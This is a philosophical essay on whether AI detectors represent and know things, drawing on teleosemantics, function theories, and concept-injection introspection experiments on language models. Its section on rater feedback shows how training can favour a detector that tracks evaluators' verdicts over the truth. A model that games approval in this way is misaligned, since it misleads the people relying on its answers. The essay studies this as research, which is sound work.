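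In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau argues that the content of a signal depends on the behaviour it leads to. Some monkeys climb trees when they hear one alarm call, look up when they hear another, and look down when they hear a third. Each call is true when the response to it would help the monkeys survive, so the calls are about leopards, eagles and snakes respectively. In a network, the later layers respond to a detector. If we treat a low loss as the counterpart of survival, the texture detector's signal is true when the answer "tumour" would match the biopsy.

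Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, apply this approach to language models. They hold that an internal state is about something in the world if it meets two conditions:

- *A causal-informational relation*: the state carries information about the thing, perhaps through a long and indirect chain of causes.
- *A history of selection*: evolution, learning or training kept the state because it carried that information.

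A language model can meet the condition about information fairly easily. It has never encountered enriched uranium, but neither have most people, and they can still think about it. Both rely on what other people have written.

The condition about selection is harder to meet, because a model trained only to predict text succeeds when it predicts the next token, whether or not the text is true. Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument is that later training can change this. They imagine training a model on the preferences of judges who always choose the answer with more truths and fewer falsehoods. A state that helps the model give true answers survives this training because it carries information about the world, so it acquires the function of carrying that information. The model can still make mistakes, since a state can have a function and fail to perform it.

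Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that predicting text may sometimes be enough. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so a model can predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorising sentences. Othello-GPT seems to track the board this way. But few subjects have rules as strict as a board game's, and Coelho Mollo and Millière expect the argument to work only in limited domains.

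Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, objects to the main argument on the grounds that training on human feedback is fairly marginal and isn't why language models are so impressive. It would therefore be odd, Grindrod argues, if this training determined whether a model's states are about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressiveness is irrelevant, because some simple animals have states that are about the world and some impressive systems may have none. That seems right. However, if a detector formed during text prediction and the later training hardly affected it, we need some reason to think that the later training preserved it because it was accurate, rather than merely leaving it alone.

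The texture detector in case A meets both conditions. It carries information about tumours, and training strengthened its influence because that information helped the network match the biopsy results.

In case B, the answer depends on whether the network uses the state that tracks the patient's sex. If it does, training kept the state because information about sex helped to find tumours. The state then has the function of carrying that information, much as a heart valve has the function of closing even though closing is only a means to pumping blood. If nothing uses the state, training didn't keep it because of anything it did, so it has no function. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) similarly concludes that a structural match between a state and something in the world gives the state content only if the system uses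 that match to succeed at a task.

Case D has the wrong history. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss a robot called SayCan, whose language model breaks instructions into steps for the robot to carry out. The developers didn't train the language model on whether the robot succeeded, so they conclude that the robot's body adds nothing to what the model's states are about. By the same reasoning, wiring in a blood test adds nothing to what the network represents until training adjusts the network to the signal. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that designers' choices can count as a kind of selection, so engineers who tried several signals and kept the most accurate one might have given that signal a function.

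A detector may have been selected to track something that matches no human concept. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the contents of a model's states may be partly or wholly "alien", because the model's training was so unlike human learning. The texture detector might represent a category that pathologists have no word for, one that includes most tumours and a few other changes in tissue. It could then correctly apply that category to a patient who has no tumour, and the mistake would lie in the step from the category to the answer "tumour".

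### What designers intend

A *design function* comes from what a thing's makers intend it to do. In *Trustworthy AI*, Kelp and Simion (2024) argue that design functions and etiological functions both determine what an AI system ought to do, and that the system is trustworthy to the extent that it is disposed to do what it ought to. Their account is about trust, but it also depends on an answer to our question. In *The Trustworthiness of AI*, Choi illustrates the two kinds of function with a satellite navigation system. The system has the design function of navigating if its makers programmed it to navigate, and the etiological function if it exists because its navigating has brought benefits.

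These can conflict. Suppose engineers design a diagnostic network to crash whenever it meets one common kind of tumour. The network follows its design when it crashes, but it is still a bad diagnostic network. Kelp and Simion would explain this by giving priority to the etiological function, since people keep building diagnostic networks because such networks find tumours. This selection acts on a type of product, whereas the selection Coelho Mollo and Millière describe happens inside a single network during training.

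Choi doubts that functions create obligations. In Choi's example, a bioengineer creates a human being with a mind set on navigating vehicles, and she survives because she is good at it. Choi argues that she has no obligation to navigate, and sees no reason why a navigation system would have one. Kelp and Simion reply that a thing ought to fulfil its function only when it is working normally in normal conditions, so a navigation system that nobody ever installs in a car has violated no obligation.

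This doesn't really answer Choi, whose navigator could be in normal conditions and still prefer to do something else. A better answer is that "ought" has a weaker sense, in which a heart ought to pump blood even though nobody would blame it for stopping. It is debatable whether that sense is strong enough for trustworthiness, but it is strong enough for proper function.

Choi also argues that a device that navigates without any obligation to do so seems at least as trustworthy as an equally reliable one that is obliged to. This is close to case B, where a state may track the patient's sex very well without being supposed to. Kelp and Simion reply with two nurseries that are alike except that one gives the children a sticker every week. They think parents may prefer the nursery with stickers, but that it isn't more trustworthy. The example shows that doing something extra needn't make a nursery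 more trustworthy, but it doesn't show that a thing with no obligation is less trustworthy than an equally reliable thing that has one.

In their reply, Kelp and Simion describe a dilemma that Carter raises for their account of trustworthiness. If only *representational* functions matter, such as identifying tumours, the account can't classify AlphaCode, a system for writing useful computer programs, as trustworthy or untrustworthy. If every function matters, the account has trouble with YouTube's recommender system, whose function is to keep people watching. If the system did this perfectly, it would count as maximally trustworthy even while promoting conspiracy theories. Nyrup raises much the same worry.

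Kelp and Simion accept the second option. They hold that the recommender is trustworthy when it comes to keeping people watching but not preventing conspiracy theories, which was never its function. Similarly, someone can be a trustworthy member of a gang. Even if this works as an account of trust, it would be a poor account of knowledge, because a system can do exactly what it is for and still mislead everyone who uses it. Plantinga avoids the problem by requiring that the relevant part of a design plan aim at truth.

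Nyrup proposes instead that an AI system's obligations come from the norms that ought to govern the social practices it takes part in. A chatbot that people consult for information would presumably be obliged to answer truthfully, even if its developers had trained it only to please. Kelp and Simion object that many machines have replaced people in factories, and it is implausible that moral norms therefore apply to the machines. The norms apply to us, and may require us to modify a system or stop using it. I think they are right about moral norms, but their objection doesn't rule out a more modest version of Nyrup's idea, in which a network that takes over a diagnostician's job becomes subject only to a standard of accuracy.

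The points above concern whole systems, but a detector is a component. Engineers intend a tumour network to find tumours, but they don't intend it to contain a texture detector, because they don't know about the texture. According to *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a paper for a 2026 conference, Hurshman (2024) argued that the components of opaque neural networks have no functions derived from intentions, because engineers lack the necessary beliefs about what the components do. If that is right, case D is the only one of the four in which the detector itself has a design function, since the engineers knew what the blood test measured and connected it for that reason.

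### What people use the system for

The conference paper replies to Hurshman with the example of ancient Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans wanted durable concrete but couldn't have conceived of these structures. The paper holds that the minerals nevertheless had the function of forming them, because that is how the minerals contributed to the concrete's purpose.

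It generalises this in two steps. A system has a *deployment function* if people design, deploy or use it to do something. A component has a deployment function if it contributes to the system's function by doing some particular thing, whether or not anyone knows about it. So if a hospital uses a network to find tumours, and the texture detector contributes by responding to the texture, then the detector is for responding to the texture, regardless of its training history.

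The paper offers three reasons for accepting deployment functions:

- They set a standard. The system is supposed to do something, so a component that fails to make its usual contribution is malfunctioning and isn't merely playing a different part.
- They allow for error. If a component is supposed to carry information about tumours and fails to, it misrepresents.
- They fit the aims of the researchers who study networks, who mostly want to predict and fix failures in the tasks that people use a model for now.

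Etiological functions explain standards and error equally well, so the case for preferring deployment functions rests on researchers' aims. This has some force. If a company trains a model to predict text and people use it to answer medical questions, an engineer investigating a wrong answer wants to know how the model's components help answer them. But the functions that help an engineer repair a network may not determine whether the network knows something.

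I see three difficulties with using deployment functions for that purpose. First, suppose the hospital buys a new scanner that doesn't show the texture properly, and the detector stops contributing to correct answers. We would naturally say that the detector can no longer do its job. But if its job is whatever it contributes, it no longer seems to have a job, so it can't be failing at one. The paper's reference to a *usual* contribution may help, but it brings back some of the detector's history.

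Another difficulty is that people can use the same system for different purposes. A nurse might ask a chatbot about a poison to treat a patient, and a novelist might ask in the same words to write a convincing murder. If only the nurse is using the chatbot to get facts, the same internal state might have the function of tracking the truth when she asks but not when the novelist does. It would be strange if the chatbot's knowledge of the answer depended on the user's purpose.

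Finally, deployment functions are very easy to acquire. If a hospital starts using the network whose random weights happen to match a trained network's, the texture detector gets its function on the first day, before anyone has checked an answer against a biopsy. Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that such a network's states have any function at first, because nothing in its history makes some of its outputs correct and others mistaken. Deployment functions could provide a standard of correctness, but they wouldn't explain why the network is so often right, and the lack of such an explanation was the reason for doubting that it knows anything.

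### Whether raters come between a model and the world

In case A, it makes little difference which of these functions we choose, because biopsy results reward finding tumours, and engineers and hospitals want the same thing. In case C, a lot depends on what human feedback selects for.

Several philosophers think that training doesn't select for a connection with the world. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, points out that teleosemantics owes its credibility to cases of animals without language, which evolution selected for tasks such as feeding and fleeing. A language model succeeds by producing adequate language, and Cojocariu argues that its selection history is connected with the world only through human raters. Ruyant proposes in *What do Large Language Models Represent?* that these models represent a class of appropriate text that their makers have constructed. *Do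 Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) adds that people can easily distort the truths that reach a model through training data and feedback.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), draws a more specific conclusion from teleosemantics. Before fine-tuning, it argues, a language model's states represent statistics about which words occur together. Fine-tuning redirects them towards the beliefs people express in text and in their judgements of the model's outputs. On this view, a state that Coelho Mollo and Millière would describe as tracking whether a drug is safe tracks whether people think it is safe.

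Coelho Mollo and Millière's point about uranium doesn't answer the ICML paper's objection, which concerns what counts as success. An indirect causal chain can't settle that. Their imagined judges rank answers by truthfulness, but strictly speaking, training rewards agreement with the judge, even when she prefers a false answer.

How Plantinga's requirement that a belief-forming process aim at truth applies to a detector depends on what the detector's response means. Suppose the response means that a statement is true, but the detector's purpose is to win approval. The detector then resembles the mechanism that makes patients overconfident because confidence helps them survive. Its outputs lack warrant, no matter how often they are correct.

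The ICML paper instead suggests that the response means that people believe the statement. On that reading, the detector can aim at truth, because there is a truth about what people believe. If it meets Plantinga's other conditions, it might give the model knowledge of human opinion. But the model answers "yes" rather than "people think so", and nothing in the detector gives that answer warrant. The paper also argues that a system can understand things without states directed at the world. Even if that is true of understanding, the model couldn't know that a drug is safe without some state that is about the drug.

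I think the argument proves too much as it stands. In case A, training rewarded agreement with laboratory reports, and laboratories make mistakes. By parity of reasoning, the texture detector would represent what laboratories report and not whether the patient has a tumour. A medical student who learns anatomy only to pass her exams also succeeds by agreeing with examiners, yet her beliefs are about bones. (She has the advantage that her mind was already suited to forming beliefs about physical objects.)

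The frog example suggests a better test. The frogs' brain activity represents flies because it helped them to reproduce *by carrying information about flies*. So we should ask what information a detector carried when it helped the model to win approval. One detector could help by registering whether statements are true, since raters usually approve of true statements, and another by registering what raters believe. They would have different functions, although the same raters rewarded both. The ICML paper would then be right only about the detector that registers beliefs, and we would need to know which of the two training favours.

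### Which detector training favours in case C

Suppose the model in case C could develop either a *truth detector*, which is right about the facts 97% of the time, or a *verdict detector*, which matches the rater's verdict 97% of the time. As before, the rater is right 90% of the time. The truth detector's errors are independent of the rater's, and the verdict detector is equally likely to miss the verdict whether the rater is right or wrong.

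Out of 1,000 questions, the rater is right about 900 and wrong about 100. If the model relies on the truth detector, training rewards it in two kinds of case:

- The rater and the detector are both right about 0.97 × 900 = 873 questions.
- They are both wrong about 0.03 × 100 = 3 questions. Since there are only two possible answers, they give the same wrong answer.

That makes 876 rewards, or 87.6%. The detector was right and the rater was wrong in 97 of the 124 unrewarded cases.

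The verdict detector matches the rater on 970 questions, so the model earns a reward 97% of the time. The detector is right about the facts when it matches a correct verdict (0.97 × 900 = 873 questions) or differs from an incorrect one (0.03 × 100 = 3 questions), so it is right 87.6% of the time.

| | Rewarded by the rater | Right about the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Truth detector | 87.6% | 97% |
| Verdict detector | 97% | 87.6% |

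Training therefore favours the verdict detector. Even a perfect truth detector would earn a reward only 90% of the time. If a rater is right a fraction *e* of the time, the truth detector earns a reward 0.97*e* + 0.03(1 − *e*) of the time, which is 0.94(1 − *e*) below the verdict detector's rate. The gap is 9.4 percentage points for this rater (*e* = 0.9), 0.94 points for one who is right 99% of the time, and zero only for one who never makes a mistake.

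A network could contain both detectors. Suppose its last layer weights their votes by the earlier formula but is trained to predict the rater's verdict, so the weights depend on how often each detector matches the rater. The verdict detector gets a weight of ln(0.97/0.03) ≈ 3.48, and the truth detector gets ln(0.876/0.124) ≈ 1.96. So training doesn't eliminate the truth detector, which still helps the network judge how confident to be. But whenever the two disagree, the network gives the verdict detector's answer. Its answers would therefore be right only 87.6% of the time, even though its truth detector is right 97% of the time.

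The calculation assumes that the model can predict the rater's verdicts this well, which requires her mistakes to follow a pattern. If she shares a popular misconception, such as that people use only a tenth of their brains, a model can learn to repeat it. But if one in ten of her verdicts is wrong because she presses the wrong button at random, nothing in the question predicts when. The model can then match her at most 90% of the time, by always giving the true answer. A truth detector that is rewarded 87.6% of the time may be the best that training can find.

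This also explains why case A is different. Laboratories make mistakes, but if nothing in a scan predicts which reports will be wrong, the network can match the reports only by tracking tumours. If a laboratory systematically mistook a harmless condition for cancer, and the condition was visible in scans, training would reward a detector that made the same mistake. So the threat comes mainly from using evaluators whose errors a model can learn, whether or not they are human.

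### Training against verified outcomes

If developers check every answer against the facts, the truth detector earns a reward 97% of the time and the verdict detector 87.6%, so the two figures are reversed. The best weights are also reversed, and the network follows the truth detector whenever the two detectors disagree.

Developers can usually verify only some answers. Suppose they verify a fraction *v* of the answers to the training questions and raters judge the rest. The truth detector then earns a reward 0.97*v* + 0.876(1 − *v*) of the time, and the verdict detector 0.876*v* + 0.97(1 − *v*) of the time. If developers verify a fifth of the answers, these rates are about 89.5% and 95.1%, so training still favours the verdict detector. The rates are equal when *v* is one half. Developers who verify only a fifth could still favour the truth detector by giving each verified question more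 than four times the weight of an unverified one.

Even this may fail if the model can distinguish the questions developers can verify from those they can't. Developers can easily check an answer in arithmetic, but often have difficulty checking one about a historical figure's motives. A network could then learn to use the truth detector for arithmetic and the verdict detector for history, and get more reward than it would by using either alone.

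Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, describe an imaginary system that resembles case C. A bank trains SmartCredit on millions of old credit cases, each scored by a human assessor. SmartCredit then gives a customer named Lucie a score of 550, and the bank rejects her mortgage application. Lucie asks what makes this number an assessment of her creditworthiness. One might suspect that it only predicts the score an assessor would have given, especially if the assessors shared a prejudice that SmartCredit could learn from the data. The bank could reduce this worry by training the system on whether borrowers repaid their loans, although it would have no repayment data for applicants the assessors turned down.

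### Functions in the four cases

These sources of function don't contribute equally to knowledge. Intentions can set a standard for a detector, but only selection for accuracy, through training or testing, explains why the detector meets it. In case C, this is a reason to ask what information the detector supplied when training rewarded it, even if the developers wanted the truth.

People's use of a system can also give one of its states a function that training didn't. In the silent version of case B, nothing in the network uses the state that tracks the patient's sex. But if a researcher uses the network and the probe together to identify patients' sex, the state helps the combined system do what it is for. That function belongs to the combined system, so it doesn't show that the network on its own is supposed to track patients' sex.

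| Case | Function from training | Function from designers' intentions | Function from present use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: texture detector | To track tumours | To find tumours, for the network; none for the detector if Hurshman is right | To respond to the texture, and so help to find tumours |
| B: detector for sex, used by the network | To track sex as a means to finding tumours | None | To track sex, if this still helps to find tumours |
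| B: detector for sex, silent | None | None | None, unless people use the probe's readings |
| C: detector shaped by raters | To track truth or raters' beliefs, depending on which information earned the rewards | To answer truthfully, for the model, if developers intended that; none for the detector if Hurshman is right | To supply whatever information helps, if people use the model to get facts |
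| D: infection signal | None until training adjusts the network to it, unless engineers' testing counts as selection | To indicate infection | To indicate infection, if the signal improves the answers |

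## Whether the AI must know that its detector is reliable

Training made the texture detector in case A accurate, and on an externalist theory that may be enough for the network's correct answers to be knowledge. But nothing in the network represents why those answers are right. If a radiologist diagnosed a tumour and her only reason was that the word "tumour" had come into her head, her colleagues would tell her to look again. Many philosophers think that a knower must be able to give a better reason than this, and the requirement would apply to machines as well as doctors.

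### The demand for access and its regress

Some internalists require a believer to have access to whatever justifies her belief. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, defends a strong version of this *access internalism*, which holds that a belief can be knowledge only if the believer can offer reasons for it as premises. Hila's example is transfinite numbers, which measure the sizes of infinite collections. Someone might accept their existence because she trusts mathematicians or because she has followed the proof. Hila thinks only following the proof gives her the highest kind of justification.

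Requiring the AI to know that its detector is reliable is attractive because a believer with no access to her reasons can't tell her good beliefs from her bad ones. BonJour made this complaint about Norman, the clairvoyant.

Externalists object that this requirement leads to an infinite regress. Suppose a radiologist believes that a patient has a tumour because the scan shows a mass with an irregular edge. Under the requirement, she also needs a justified belief that irregular edges indicate cancer. For that belief to be justified, she needs accessible reasons for it, perhaps from her training, and a justified belief that those reasons support it. Each belief requires another, more complicated one, and nobody has infinitely many such beliefs.

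An internalist could require only that she be aware of the edge, without any belief about what it indicates. Bergmann objects that if her awareness includes a judgement that the edge is relevant, the regress begins. If it doesn't, he argues, her diagnosis could seem as arbitrary to her as Norman's belief should seem to him, which requiring access was meant to prevent. Some internalists answer that a few things, such as a pain or a very simple step of logic, are evident without further support. This may be right about pains, but a link between tissue and cancer isn't evident in that way to anyone.

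### Sosa's apt belief

Ernest Sosa's theory keeps part of the internalist demand and tries to avoid the regress. He compares a belief to an archer's shot. A shot is *apt* only if it hits the target because of the archer's skill. If one gust blows a well-aimed arrow off course and another blows it back, the shot is skilful and accurate but not apt. Similarly, a belief is apt if it is true because of the believer's competence.

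Sosa calls apt belief *animal knowledge*. *Reflective knowledge* also requires a perspective on one's own reliability, which Hila, quoting Sosa, describes as "an awareness of the reliability of their belief-forming process". Roughly, the believer must have an apt belief that her original belief is apt. The regress stops there because the second belief only has to be apt and doesn't need a third belief to endorse it.

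If the network's answers are beliefs, those in case A are good candidates for animal knowledge, since the network identifies tumours correctly through an ability it acquired in training. In the hospital whose faulty scanner prints the texture at random, a correct answer is more like a lucky hit, as with the arrow that the wind blew back on course. Neither network has reflective knowledge, because neither has a state that represents how reliable its detector is.

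### Hila's argument about language models

Hila argues that language models have something like animal knowledge but no reflective knowledge. They generalise reliably from data but have no access to the reasons their outputs are well founded. They also lack access to the facts, because people control their training samples and because, in Hila's view, they can't evaluate evidence. Hila concludes that models reliably pass on what humans have already reasoned out, and that a new pattern that a model finds counts as knowledge only once people can explain it.

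This is a fairly good description of a chatbot repeating Pythagoras's theorem, but it doesn't fit the texture detector or the chess concepts that researchers found in AlphaZero, which nobody had reasoned out beforehand. Requiring people to explain a new pattern also seems too strict. Doctors knew that aspirin relieved pain because they had seen it work, long before anyone knew how it did so. People also depend on samples that others control, as a radiologist does when she learns from scans and laboratory reports that her teachers chose.

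Hila's claim about reflective access is harder to assess. Hila cites the persistence of *hallucinations*, plausible but false outputs, as evidence of models' limits. But a false answer shows only that the model was wrong about the world, and a person with reflective knowledge of many things can be wrong about others. Hila also says that reflective access cannot be engineered because nobody can formalise it mathematically. But training produced the texture detector even though nobody had formalised it. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether models have any reflective access.

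Experiments could test separately whether a model registers how reliable an answer is and whether it registers what the answer is based on. People can have the first ability without the second. An experienced chess player may know that her hunches about endgames are usually right without knowing what prompts them. Sosa's reflective knowledge mainly requires a view of one's own reliability, whereas Hila also requires access to a belief's grounds.

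### Whether confidence matches accuracy

A model is somewhat sensitive to its own reliability if it is more confident when it is more likely to be right. Its confidence is *calibrated* if 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct, and likewise at every other level of confidence.

Suppose a medical model answers 1,000 questions. It gives 600 answers with 95% confidence, and 480 of them (80%) are right. It gives the other 400 with 60% confidence, and 200 of them (50%) are right. The expected calibration error, a common measure, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers. Here it is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.13. The model's confidence is therefore 13 percentage points too high on average, but it is still informative, because the more confident answers are more often right. If the model had stated 68% confidence every time, it would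 have been perfectly calibrated, since 680 answers were right, but its confidence would have been useless for deciding which answers to trust.

Kadavath and colleagues trained models, with some success, to predict whether they knew the answer to a question without reference to the answer itself (cited in Comșa and Shanahan, 2025, *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*). This is similar to a student judging that she knows a country's capital before she has recalled its name.

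Good calibration still doesn't show that a model represents its own reliability. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) note in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that confidence can correlate with accuracy simply because both depend on the evidence about the question. When the tumour network gives a probability of 0.9, that is an estimate about the patient, and it would have been lower if the texture had been fainter. If a new scanner made the texture a poor guide to cancer, a network that tracked its own reliability would become less confident, whereas one that only passed on the strength of the texture would stay just as confident.

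### Guessing the sampling temperature

Comșa and Shanahan studied whether a model can report a setting that affects its own output. A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and the system picks one at random. The *sampling temperature*, *T*, controls how random the choice is. Before picking, the system raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so they add up to 1. Suppose the only possible tokens have probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 at a temperature of 1.

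| Temperature | Likeliest token | Middle token | Least likely token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.962 | 0.034 | 0.004 |
| 1.0 | 0.800 | 0.150 | 0.050 |
| 1.5 | 0.673 | 0.221 | 0.106 |

Text written at a high temperature is more surprising and sometimes incoherent. Users set the temperature, and the model has no direct access to it.

Comșa and Shanahan used Gemini Pro 1.0, a model from Google. When they asked it to estimate its temperature, it usually denied having one. They then asked it to write a sentence about elephants and judge from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and answered "low". At 1.5, it wrote about "relentless hordes" stampeding across flood plains and answered "high". These are illustrations. They say that the model's judgements were not always accurate, but they don't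 report how often it was right.

Comșa and Shanahan use a deliberately lightweight definition of introspection, on which a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and is causally linked to it. They count the model's correct answers about its temperature as introspection because the temperature affected the style of its sentence, and the model inferred the temperature from that style. By contrast, when Gemini Pro 1.5 described how it had written a poem about elephants, it claimed to have read the poem aloud several times. They attribute that description to imitation of human writers.

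Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, objects that the model might only be inferring its temperature from past behaviour. A human reader could make the same inference from the sentence about stampeding hordes. Such an inference also allows a kind of mistake that Zakharova, following the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker, thinks genuine introspection excludes. If I feel a pain, I can't be right that someone is in pain but wrong that it is me. A model that reads another model's text as its own could be right about the temperature but wrong about whose it is. Comșa and Shanahan acknowledge that any model could receive another's conversation and continue as if it had taken part.

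This is a good reason not to call the temperature judgement introspection in the ordinary sense, but it doesn't prevent such judgements from contributing to reflective knowledge. A doctor can learn from her records that she misses one fracture in ten, although a colleague could learn it in the same way. A model could do something similar within a single task. Comșa and Shanahan describe a method of sampling several answers to the same question and treating agreement between them as a sign of certainty. This would expose a wild guess but not a popular misconception that the model had learned well, because the model would repeat the same mistake each time.

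### Injecting a concept into a model's activations

To test for access that doesn't depend on reading the output, a researcher can change a model's internal state and ask about the change. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with Claude, a family of models from the company Anthropic. The experiment had four steps:

1. Record the model's activations when someone asks it to talk about a particular word, such as "dust".
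2. Subtract its average activations for other words, which leaves a pattern associated with dust.
3. Tell the model that a researcher may inject "thoughts" into its activations, and ask whether it detects one.
4. Add the pattern to the activations at one layer while the model reads the question and answers.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 reported an injected thought and named the concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. A success counted only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so the model could not have inferred the injection from its own words. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released models that Lindsey tested reported one. Injecting the patterns also didn't make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" to unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no".

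Failure was more common than success. After an injection of "ocean", one response was "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The concept had influenced the answer, but the model had not accurately reported it. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had noticed the concept.

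### Replications in other models

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in two large open-weight models. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) used a smaller model and a stricter design. They injected the concept while the model processed an earlier exchange whose wording was already fixed, and removed it before asking the question, so the model could detect the injection only through what remained of its earlier processing.

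| Experiment | Model | Reported a real injection | Reported an injection when there was none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | about 20%, naming the concept | 0 of 100 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B | up to 53.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B | up to 31.7% | 0 of 50 |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, no explanation | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, with explanation | 39.9% | 0.8% |

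The percentages aren't strictly comparable. Lederman and Mahowald left out incoherent responses and tried many layers, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues measured the probability of "yes" instead of collecting answers.

In Lederman and Mahowald's experiment, the models were much better at reporting that something had happened than at naming the injected concept. Qwen named the concept correctly at most 13.9% of the time, and Llama at most 12.9%. Qwen made 4,733 wrong guesses, and 74.8% of them were "apple". If Qwen had partial access to the concept, its wrong guesses should have been related to it. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect an anomaly without detecting its content, and that they name the concept correctly only because the injection also makes them more likely to mention it.

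An experiment designed to separate detection from naming placed the concept word in the model's earlier reply, in place of "Ok". At one layer, this raised Qwen's rate of correct naming from 6.1% to 23.8%. The largest rise in its detection rate at any layer was 11.4 percentage points.

Some of Qwen's apparent detections may not be real. At many layers, it was as likely to say "yes" when asked whether *another* model had received an injection as when asked about itself. Even at a layer and strength where it did better on questions about itself, it claimed in 29% of trials to feel that it had hands, and said in 16.3% of its coherent answers that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injections more often than it made either of these claims, so Lederman and Mahowald think a real effect remains.

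Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found more evidence that the model had information about which concept was injected. They gave it a numbered list of nine concepts and read its preferred answer from a late layer. With the best prompt, it identified "programming" 99.9% of the time when that was the injected concept and "death" 89% of the time, but it never identified "cats" or "bread". The probability of "yes" approached 100% around layers 58 to 62 of 64, then fell sharply in the last few layers. Like the facts Gekhman and colleagues' probes recovered, the information was present in the model but often missing from its answer.

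The explanation that raised detection from 0.3% to 39.9% was a document about how a model could access its earlier processing. The same document lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing. With the document, the Qwen model's accuracy was 84% when the prompt wrongly described the intervention as retraining of the model's weights, and 70% when the prompt correctly described the injection. So a correct "yes" does not necessarily show that the model detected what the researchers had done.

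### Injections and odd prompts

In Lindsey's experiment, every trial was either normal or had a concept injected into the model's activations, so a model could succeed by detecting anything unusual. To test for this, Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept, but nobody changed the activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B could distinguish injections from normal trials, but they also reported injections in many of the trials where only the prompt was unusual.

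Singh and colleagues asked the models to choose between an injection, a manipulated prompt and nothing. Llama-3.1-70B performed near chance and mostly chose "injection", while Qwen-3-32B mostly chose "nothing". Gemma-3-27B also failed this test, although it had done fairly well on the simpler one.

These results show that success in the original task is weak evidence of access to internal states, but they don't show that the models have no such access. A person may hear a faint hum without being able to tell whether it comes from the refrigerator or her own ears. Singh and colleagues agree that a system could similarly monitor its states without knowing where they came from. They also couldn't test the Claude models that Lindsey used. In another of Lindsey's experiments, those models could copy a sentence correctly while also reporting a concept injected over it, which suggests some ability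 to distinguish an injection from text.

Singh and colleagues also examined a study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues that bears on whether a model can tell what its answer is based on. The study gave models false information, such as that the capital of France is Rome, and used their activations to measure how strongly they favoured the answer learned in training or the one in the prompt. It sorted the strengths into three groups and asked the models to predict the group from examples. For the learned answer, Llama 3-70B was right 46% of the time and Gemma 3-27B 48%. Singh and colleagues then trained simple classifiers on the representations of just two words, such as "France" and "Rome", before the model had processed them in context. The classifiers were right 50% and 57% of the time. The models might have predicted the result from the words in the question, much as someone might guess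 that people are surer about Paris than about the capital of a small island.

### Whether detecting one's own states is introspection

Lindsey requires an introspective report to be accurate and to depend causally on the state it describes, and that dependence must not run through the model's own output. The report must also come from an internal representation *of* the state, such as a representation of having a thought about love, and not just from an impulse to say "love". Lindsey doesn't claim to have demonstrated such representations directly.

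Singh and colleagues think that accurate reports alone can never show that a system represents its states as its own. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever the size of its activations passed a threshold. It would often be right, and it would have direct access to the relevant state, but it needn't represent that state as its own. To find out whether a language model does more than this, researchers would have to examine the mechanism that produces its reports.

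Zakharova has a similar worry about the lightweight definition. She thinks it counts ordinary self-regulation as introspection, since many complex systems monitor their own states and adjust their behaviour. She also argues that introspection requires a persistent subject who has the states, and that language models only appear to be one. Different data centres may process different parts of a conversation, and nothing in the model provides the psychological continuity of a human life. A fictional character's diary can likewise read like introspection although the character does not exist.

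If Zakharova is right that there is no subject, the problem extends beyond introspection, since there would also be nobody to know that a patient has a tumour. But knowledge may not require a lasting subject. A person with severe amnesia can presumably know that she is in pain, or that there is a cup in front of her, even if she will forget it within a minute.

Her point about self-regulation is stronger, but it matters less for reliability. A hospital can use a threshold rule that predicts its network's errors well, whether or not the rule counts as introspection.

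### A self-report as another detector

A model's report about its own condition depends on an internal state that varies with that condition. This state is also a detector, but it detects a condition in the system rather than in a patient. The same questions arise about how reliable it is, what environment it suits and what training selected it to do.

How often a positive report is right depends on how common the condition is, as it did in the screening clinic. Suppose a model correctly reports 20% of injections and makes no false reports in 100 trials. Its true rate of false reports could still be 3%, since a run of 100 trials without one would then occur about one time in twenty (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048). At that rate, if half of all trials contained injections, a positive report would be right 0.10/(0.10 + 0.015) ≈ 87% of the time. If only one conversation in 1,000 contained an injection, it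 would be right 0.0002/(0.0002 + 0.02997) ≈ 0.7% of the time.

Self-reports can also go wrong in an unsuitable environment. Lindsey forced Opus 4.1 to begin a reply with the irrelevant word "bread", and the model later described the word as an accident. But when Lindsey injected the concept of bread into the model's activations from before that reply, it accepted the word as intended. The model's judgement seems to depend on a record of its earlier states, so altering that record can make the judgement wrong.

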